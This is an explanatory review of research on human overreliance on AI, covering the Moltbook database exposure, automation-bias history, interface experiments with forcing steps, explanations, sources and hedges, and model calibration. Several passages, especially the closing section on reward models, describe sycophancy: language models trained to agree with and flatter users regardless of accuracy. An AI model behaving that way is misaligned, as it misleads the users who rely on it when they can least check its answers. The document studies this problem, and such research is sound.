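# Institutional and Technical Responses to Human Overreliance on AI

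## Overreliance on AI and the dispute over where to act

People overrely on an AI system when they accept a wrong output or leave the system a decision they should have made themselves. A programmer who puts AI-written code online with a security hole has overrelied on the AI. One such case became public in early February 2026. The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users with little supervision), had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site. He had supplied the plan, and an AI system had written the program. Researchers at the security company Wiz then browsed the site as ordinary visitors would and, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, within minutes found a key that let anyone read and change everything in its database. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may see which rows, as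 Wiz's Gal Nagli explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, but Moltbook's database had no such rules.

The same thing happens outside software. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief with six precedents invented by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. People who take such episodes seriously disagree about what to change. Some focus on institutions, education and regulation, others focus on how developers build models and interfaces, and a third group thinks neither approach works without the other.

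### What counts as overreliance

*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, defines overreliance as users starting to accept incorrect AI outputs. Ibrahim and colleagues also include delegating decisions that people ought not to delegate. Whether code is insecure is a question of fact, and a more accurate model will write less insecure code. But even a much better chatbot may not make it acceptable for a judge to let it choose a sentence, because that depends on the judge's duties.

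On either definition, overreliance is something a person does, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time and effort also matter. A programmer with a deadline may publish AI-generated code that he does not trust, while a colleague who trusts the tool writes her code by hand because starting it takes more effort than it saves. A survey of how much people trust AI therefore does not measure how often they overrely on it.

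Underreliance is the opposite error, in which a person rejects or ignores AI advice that would have improved the result. Lee and See give examples of both errors from older kinds of automation. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. This is hard because the person has to tell the two apart at the moment of deciding. A measure that only makes people warier may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

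Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement, is one of several causes of overreliance. A tired reviewer without this bias can still approve an error. Dependence is a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement, skill or relationships, as when a programmer no longer writes anything unaided or a lonely person turns to a chatbot instead of friends. It can lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Dependence and deskilling can occur even when the machine is right, as when a navigation app that never errs leaves its user unable to read a map.

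### From control rooms to chatbots

Psychologists encountered overreliance on automation in process plants and cockpits long before chatbots existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined plants in which a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by for emergencies. She observed that engineers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the process and take over when needed, and automation makes people worse at both. Skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator may perform like a novice when taking over, which is usually when something has gone wrong. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.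 Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When a plant installs a computer because it decides better than a person, the person also lacks a standard for checking its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Not all of this applies to office work with AI. A lawyer has hours to check a citation in a draft brief, while the operator of a failing reactor might have seconds. But office workers' skills also fade, and their attention also wanders.

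In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglect of it, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for how this affects human performance. Such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Their account already raises the present dispute over where to act, since an operator who fails to notice a fault may be working in conditions that an engineer or a manager created.

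Research on AI advice surged around 2020. Most of it used systems that predict a single label, such as whether a scan shows disease, so experimenters could count how often people followed a wrong one. Large language models make this kind of counting harder, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain. User and chatbot go back and forth, and the chatbot's wording may shape how the user thinks about a problem well before it recommends anything. A single answer can mix correct and incorrect sentences. People also ask the same system both questions with checkable answers and questions without them, such as those about a career or a relationship. Coding agents add to the difficulty. Moltbook's founder, for example, received an entire working website rather than a single piece of advice to accept or reject.

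### Where one can act

Ibrahim and colleagues group the influences on overreliance by whether they come from the model, the system or the user. The model influences they list are human-like language, confident wording and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. System influences, where "system" usually means the interface, include explanations, signs of uncertainty and frictions such as an extra click before the user can continue. User influences are limited time, uneven expertise and a habit of generalising from an AI system's successes in one field to its abilities in another.

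Organisations and the law shape all three from outside. An employer decides whether to buy an AI system, who reviews its output, and how long the reviewer has. Legislators can place duties on the company that puts a system on the market or on the body that uses it in its work, which EU law calls the provider and the deployer.

At Moltbook, a model trained to add access rules might have closed the hole, as might a coding tool that held back publication until someone had tested the database. The founder could have learnt that access rules exist and checked for them. In a larger firm, a colleague might have had to approve the launch, and a regulator could have made that approval a legal requirement. These measures can be combined, but they compete for money and attention. Education is hard to place among them, because Ibrahim and colleagues list it as something AI researchers are well placed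 to do, but when discussing the dispute they group it with regulation as a measure that falls short without technical work.

### The dispute as Ibrahim and colleagues frame it

In a position paper for AI researchers, published in September 2025 and revised in May 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing overreliance must become central to work on language models. One objection they answer is that technical improvements and better interaction design will prove fruitless because the core of the problem is societal and institutional. They agree that regulation and societal resilience are critical, but say these measures "hit a ceiling" without technical advances. They argue that regulators cannot put rules into effect without precise metrics that show when and where overreliance occurs, and that education may become less and less effective when the design of the systems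 encourages people to overrely.

Neither version of this objection is attributed to anyone. The objection also conflates the moderate claim that society should deal with overreliance *primarily* through institutions with the much stronger claim that technical work is fruitless. Someone can easily accept the first and reject the second. For example, Ben Green's proposal that public agencies justify an algorithm and obtain public approval before adopting it would make sense even if designers could improve interfaces a good deal.

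Some parts of the reply are also weaker than others. It is plausible that lessons in caution work less well against a system built to please, and an experiment could test this. The claim that effective regulation requires precise measurement goes much further, and Ibrahim and colleagues offer no example of a rule that failed for lack of a metric. Even if every part of the reply holds, it shows that institutions need technical work, but not whether technical work needs institutions. That question is pressing where a company earns more the more people use its product, and so has little reason to limit that use.

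They also answer people who expect the problem to fade as models improve. They argue that errors become harder to detect as AI systems become more capable, because the outputs look more convincing. This is close to Bainbridge's irony about successful automation, but it doesn't show that more errors will get through. Suppose a model gets ten answers out of a hundred wrong and a user catches half of the errors, so five get through. A better model makes four errors, and the user, now complacent, catches none. The user accepts all of the errors instead of half, yet four get through instead of five. The net effect in practice depends on the model's error rate, the share of errors users catch, and how much harm each accepted error does.

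### How common and how serious

Ibrahim and colleagues also consider the objection that overreliance may be too rare to deserve the effort. They reply that evidence is scarce partly because researchers lack valid methods for measuring overreliance on language models. That is fair, but without a valid measure nobody can show that overreliance is common, either.

For the revised paper, Ibrahim and colleagues counted incidents of overreliance. They took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, and gave the title and description of each to three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They asked the models to look for cases in which, for example, people had followed AI recommendations uncritically or had left a decision to AI alone when it needed human judgement. An entry counted only if all three models marked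 it as overreliance, which they did for 147 entries (11%).

One member of the team then labelled 100 entries by hand without seeing the models' votes, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. The published figures imply that the models had marked 37 of the 100 entries, and that the coder confirmed 26 of these and found another 11 among the entries the models had not marked. The figure of 37 does not fit the paper's description of the sample as half marked and half unmarked. If the same proportions held across the whole database, the coder would have found overreliance in roughly 310 entries instead of 147. This estimate is crude, but it gives an idea of how much the total depends on who does the labelling. Ibrahim and colleagues regard the labels as good enough only for describing trends.

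Even perfect labels would not turn the count into a rate, because nobody records how often people receive a wrong output or face a decision they should not delegate. The 11% is a share of reported incidents, not of all the occasions on which people used AI. An accepted error enters the database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. An invented precedent in a court filing is therefore much more likely to be recorded than a wrong figure in an internal memo. Bainbridge described the same obstacle in 1983, noting that people may report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from.

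Counts of software flaws have the same weakness. Researchers at Georgia Tech attributed at least 35 vulnerabilities disclosed in March 2026 to AI-generated code, up from six in January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks*. So Moltbook was not an isolated case. But the increase could mean that programmers became more careless, that they published more AI-written code, or that the researchers got better at tracing it.

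No rate is available, but expert opinion gives some idea of how seriously specialists take the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing the group's ratings and reasons. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by severity over the next five years. Even so, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths, assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk tend to give higher figures than practised forecasters do.

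The gap between eighth and twentieth arises partly because all the experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. The severity scale may also contribute, because it covers ten kinds of harm, including death, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but has no heading for lost skills or emotional dependence. Yet the risk category explicitly includes emotional dependence, as well as the exploitation of users' trust by malicious actors, so neither rank applies only to overreliance in the narrower sense.

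The panel assigned the highest responsibility for addressing nearly all the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It gave users a moderate share at most. These ratings favour combining technical and institutional work over advising users, but only as a view about who should act. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures are effective. One participant doubted that effectiveness would be enough, writing that firms that buy or license AI models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" and have reasons and incentives to do so.

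## The case for changing the interface

People who want to change the interface argue that it makes accepting an AI system's answer easier than checking it. The answer is already on the screen, so accepting it takes a click at most, while checking it takes time and thought. The answer usually turns out to be right, which makes the checking seem wasted. On this view, a user who accepts a wrong answer is taking the easiest option the interface offers, and isn't necessarily lazy or ignorant. A designer can reduce the difference in effort by making acceptance harder or checking easier.

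They also argue that a change to the screen reaches every user at the moment of decision, whereas a training course reaches only those who attend, and they have to remember it weeks later. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) take this argument from medicine in *To Trust or to Think*, citing studies in which checklists and pauses during diagnosis improved doctors' accuracy more than lessons about bias did.

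### How the devices work

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think before they accept advice. For example, users may have to give their own answer before they see the AI's, and can then revise it. Designers expect people who have committed to an answer to notice a disagreement and wonder about its cause, whereas people who see the AI's answer first tend to reason from it. A gentler method is to delay the advice by, say, 30 seconds, so that users may form a view while they wait. On-demand advice appears only when the user clicks a button. Designers hope people will think harder about advice they asked for, and resist it less than advice they never wanted.

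Other devices give users something to check. An explanation gives reasons for the answer, and a user may spot a flaw in them. A source link leads to a document that the AI system did not write. Highlighting colours the doubtful parts of an answer. A language model builds its text from small units called tokens and gives each one a probability, so software can colour the low-probability tokens. A disclaimer is a fixed sentence telling users to verify what they read. A model can also express doubt in its own wording, but that depends largely on how developers train it. With approval steps, an agent stops before an action such as publishing a website or deleting files, shows what it is about to do, and waits for a person to agree.

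Any of these interface changes might only replace overreliance with underreliance, so a fair test must measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they follow right advice.

### Making people think first

Buçinca and her colleagues ran the experiment that made cognitive forcing a standard idea in research on AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the same material. A further group had no AI.

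When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of the choices made with a plain explanation and 48% of those made with a forcing design, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). The share of correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. For the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not statistically significant.

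Across all the meals, however, forcing made no difference to performance. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with plain explanations, and they got the full decision right 33% and 35% of the time, respectively. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it must have hurt when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing. Forcing changed which errors people made more than how many they made. That can still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one, as it might with a drug dose.

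Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment gives designers no basis for choosing among them. They did find differences among participants. On the full decision, when the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient, both groups gained about equally, so support for the worry that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think depends on the measure used. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

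On-demand advice looks weaker in newer experiments. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident in their answers than people without it.

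Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their participants had to open the chat and ask before they got advice, and that small effort evidently did not make most of them scrutinise the reply. But nobody in the experiment received advice unasked, so people might have followed it even more often if it had simply appeared. The people who opened the chat may also have been those who had no answer of their own.

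### When an explanation is worth reading

Designers earlier hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance. If an AI system gave its reasons, people would presumably notice bad ones and reject the answer. This mostly failed in experiments around 2020, where people followed wrong advice as often with explanations as without them, or more often. One interpretation was that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If that were the only cause, designers might as well give up on explanations.

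In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people weigh effort against what a correct answer is worth to them when deciding whether to rely on the AI or engage with the task. They can engage by solving the task alone or by verifying the AI's answer. An explanation changes their decision only if it makes verifying much easier, and in many earlier experiments the explanations did not. In reading-comprehension tasks, for instance, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

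Suppose a correct answer earns a person 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. A perfect check corrects the one answer in five that is wrong, so it is worth ten cents on average. If the effort of checking feels like more than ten cents' worth, accepting the answer unchecked is sensible. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same check is worth half a cent. People may therefore read an explanation from a mediocre system but skip the same explanation from a better one. The calculation also counts only what the user gains. The founder of Moltbook would have weighed his own time against his own losses, but his users' data was at risk too.

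Vasconcelos and her colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to what people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

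The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the large mazes, where finding the way alone was laborious but following a coloured line was not. It made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. The estimated difference in the large mazes was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). These figures are on the statistical model's scale, so they show that the effect is real but can't be read as the percentage of people it would help. Participants also solved more of the large mazes correctly when they had the path, so it did more than make them warier of the AI.

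The form of the explanation mattered as much. When the researchers replaced the coloured line with a list of directions ("left, up, right"), overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. When they turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw that version, in an exploratory study, but the result fits the account, since checking took almost no effort. In the last study, participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to read or were for harder mazes.

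So the account can explain why earlier experiments failed and why these succeeded. It is less clear how far the result carries over to language models. A wrong path in a maze crosses a wall somewhere, which anyone can see. But a language model can support a false statement with a fluent paragraph that has no obvious error. To check the statement, a user needs knowledge of the subject or another source, which the explanation doesn't provide.

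### Putting the evidence within reach

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of adding explanations and source links to language-model answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The questions were deliberately hard, and fewer than half of pilot participants had answered each one correctly. A fictional AI called Theta gave each participant four right and four wrong answers. In each group of four, one answer had an explanation, one had three source links, one had both and one had neither.

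Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants. Kim and colleagues report the figures in the first two columns of figures in the table. The last two columns are calculated from those, and the final one is based on the assumption that people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way.

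| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | User's accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time | User's accuracy if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When the AI is right half the time, as in the experiment, showing sources alone leads to the best decisions. When it is right 90% of the time, sources alone work less well than explanations alone, because there are few wrong answers to catch and people with only sources pass up more of the right ones. Showing both works best once the AI's accuracy reaches about 57%. The best design therefore depends on how accurate the AI is, and designers who judge an interface only by how much overreliance it prevents could choose one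 that makes decisions worse.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Because participants chose whether to click, the difference may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Even 37% is low, given that the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Links may be worse in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues warn that AI search tools often cite pages that do not support their statements, and that a fake source might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

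If clicking away to another website is too much trouble, a designer can put the documents on the same screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did this with 208 people who judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Beside each verdict were two documents that participants could click to open. This time 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The cost-benefit account predicts such an increase, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed. For example, participants were told that the documents were reasonably reliable, and they chose between using the AI's verdict and saying that the claim needed more research, instead of having to find the answer themselves.

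Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. Because every participant had the documents, it is unknown how much the documents contributed to this. Warren and colleagues varied the explanation. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage. Reliance did not differ significantly among the three, but 83% of the people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations apparently replaced some checking, though without measurable harm in this case.

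In trial sessions of an early version of the task, evidence was easy to reach, and people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI because they could settle the claim without it. The researchers then added a time limit and changed the question so that participants would have to consider the AI's verdict. Relying on the documents was a nuisance in an experiment on AI advice, but it may be the best outcome for someone who needs to know whether a claim is true.

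In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the same experiment, Sun (2026) explains why documents and explanations are not interchangeable. An explanation can be plausible, meaning it reads well and makes sense, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A third quality, utility, is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. Someone who finds an explanation convincing has judged its plausibility and may have learnt nothing about whether the answer is right.

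A contradiction in an explanation can alert readers to a wrong answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, one explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. With only three such explanations, differences between the questions could account for some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That would make checking easier, as the blue line did in the maze, but only while models still produce contradictory explanations.

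### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions for advice from language models. The study recruited 400 people online and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Answering first is a cognitive forcing step, and the comparison group did it too, so the experiment measures what each intervention added to that step.

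Bo and colleagues showed one group a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a second group, they highlighted uncertain words in red or pink. They gave the third group the reasoning without the answer, so participants had to draw the conclusion themselves. To measure reliance, they counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

On the LSAT questions, people with ordinary advice switched to it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. These figures were 52% and 38% with highlighting, and 58% and 37% with the answer withheld. Both devices significantly reduced overreliance. People also seem to have followed right advice less often, but that drop was not statistically significant. With the disclaimer, people switched to right advice more often (71%) and to wrong advice less often (44%). It was the only device with this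 pattern, and the only one that significantly improved the ratio between the two figures (p = 0.04).

One sentence of boilerplate is unlikely to be the best tool available, and the evidence for it is thin. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio for each of three devices, once on the LSAT questions and three times on the jars, where they used three different definitions of reliance. One result at this significance level among twelve comparisons is not much more than chance would produce. Final scores on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed warning to lose its effect as people get used to it, and their median participant spent under ten minutes on the whole study.

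In the jar task, no device improved the balance between following good and bad advice. One device withheld the answer, so people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many did not bother. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the share who followed bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who followed good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. This is what one should expect on the cost-benefit account, because the device made the advice harder to use without making it easier to check.

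It is still unclear how much friction is too much. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a theoretical paper, hypothesizes that friction helps up to a point, but that too much overloads people's working memory and they give in to the AI anyway. The jar task suggests that friction can also fail because people lose patience and go back to their own guess.

Highlighting can also mislead users, because the colour shows only that the model gave a word a low probability. This can happen when several other words would have served equally well, so it does not show that the statement is doubtful. A user who doesn't know this may distrust a correct sentence because of its phrasing and accept a false one because none of its words are highlighted.

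### Giving people a reason to check

According to the cost-benefit account, people will also check more if a correct answer is worth more to them. In the fourth maze study, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less in the 50-cent half.

Shaw and Nave obtained a larger improvement in their third experiment, with 450 people online. Half of them received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learnt immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the payments and feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still followed wrong advice more often than not. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time instead of 87.6%. Most of the screen devices did not improve people's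 ability to tell good advice from bad this much.

The experiment combined rewards for accuracy with feedback, so it cannot show which one caused the effect. Designers can build feedback into software when the right answer soon becomes known, as when a test fails or a forecast misses. But a lawyer who cites an invented case might hear nothing until a judge looks it up. Rewards for accuracy are mostly up to employers, so this result supports changing working conditions at least as much as it supports changing the interface.

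One of Shaw and Nave's findings fits the cost-benefit account less well. In their second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit made careful checking harder, so under that account they should have followed wrong advice more often. Their accuracy fell, but they followed wrong advice at about the same rate as people without a time limit (72.3% and 74.6%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, time pressure appeared to increase uncritical acceptance, though the estimate was imprecise. Effort clearly matters, but people may also accept wrong advice because it looks right, and in these puzzles the wrong answer was chosen to be tempting.

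### Whether people and AI decide better together

Designers who reduce overreliance usually want to improve decisions, and there is broader evidence on decision quality. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

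People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The results varied a great deal, depending largely on who was better to begin with. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and together they reached 69%. The AI also scored 73% on photographs of birds, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

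Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well the combinations performed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less time on them and more on dividing the work, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments had tried this. Defenders of explanations can reply that the average mixes cases in which an explanation made the AI's answer easy to check with many in which it did not. The meta-analysis did not sort experiments by how hard checking was, so it cannot settle the point. Most of the experiments also involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When the task is to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination may do better than the person or the AI alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues had only 34 such results, and the average gain could be due to chance.

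These figures are a problem for interface designers, and the problem grows as AI improves. When the AI is better than its user, anything that makes the user follow it less, whether or not it is right, will tend to make decisions worse. A person who accepted every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time would do better than all four groups in the table above. The remaining arguments for friction in such tasks are that some errors are much worse than others, or that a person must decide for legal or ethical reasons even if the AI does better on average. When a person must decide, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and people using AI usually do better.

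### Approval steps for agents

All of these experiments concern single answers. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces a result, and a person who approves the result approves all of those steps together. If a tool had asked Moltbook's founder for approval before publishing, he would probably have given it, because to find the problem he would have had to notice that a set of database rules was missing from a program he had not written.

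An approval step of this kind adds one click to accepting the agent's work but makes checking it no easier. If the agent asks often, people are likely to click through without reading, as they do with familiar disclaimers. It makes more sense to interrupt them rarely, before actions that are hard to undo, and to show them something they can judge at a glance. Before the launch, for example, the tool could have tried to read the database as an ordinary visitor and shown the founder the private messages it found. He could then have seen that something was wrong without knowing what an access rule is. But somebody would have had to think of that test beforehand, and it would have caught only the faults it was designed to find.

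## The case for changing the model

An interface designer has to work with whatever the model produces. If the model states false answers as confidently as true ones, a user who doesn't know the subject can judge them by little except how they sound. People who want to change the model argue that overreliance begins with these answers. Users take confidence, warmth and agreement as signs of accuracy, and common training methods encourage all three whether or not the answer is accurate. Proponents argue that training can also remove these tendencies, and that a better model would then improve every product companies build on it, including those whose designers never thought about overreliance.

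### How well users can judge an answer

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Its confidence may be a probability inside the model or how sure the answer sounds, and the two can differ. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that the internal probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but still overconfident when they had no options to choose from. Users usually see only the written answer, not the model's internal probabilities.

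Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches the user. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

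In the second half of the study, the models began their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence followed the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then analyzed only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. This result is a simulation, because no participant had used a model whose wording matched its internal probability throughout.

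Their decisions did not improve either. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They had learnt which of its answers were doubtful, but didn't know better ones. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time.

### What "I'm not sure, but..." changes

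A warning may help people more when they can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI system, four of them right and four wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

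Participants who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. They also agreed with the AI less often (74.8% compared with 80.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Participants without AI got 74.2% right, at least as good as the other groups, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

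The first-person hedge reduced overreliance, but much remained. When the AI was wrong, participants in that group answered correctly 52.0% of the time with a hedge and 43.6% without one. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If these estimates held generally, hedging would help only on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right, and hedging on the answers most likely to be right would make decisions slightly worse. This calculation is rough because it rests on an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but it gives a reason to prefer calibrated hedges to blanket ones.

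Participants also reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of those without. However, people who saw the hedges were less willing to use the system, which is a drawback for the developer. They rated their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale instead of 3.25.

### How human ratings reward agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it so that people find its responses more useful. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two responses to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which response a rater would choose. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the second model.

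A rater who can check the facts may pick the correct response even if it contradicts the user. A rater who can't check them is influenced more by the response's manner. Suppose that on questions raters can't check, they choose the response that agrees with the user three times out of four. The usual statistical model of these choices turns that three-to-one preference into a score difference *d* of ln 3, or about 1.1. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^(*d*/β), where β sets how strongly the developer keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by nine. A model that used to agree with the user half the time would then agree nine times out of ten, although raters preferred agreement only three times out of four. Users probably need honest answers most on the questions that raters can't check.

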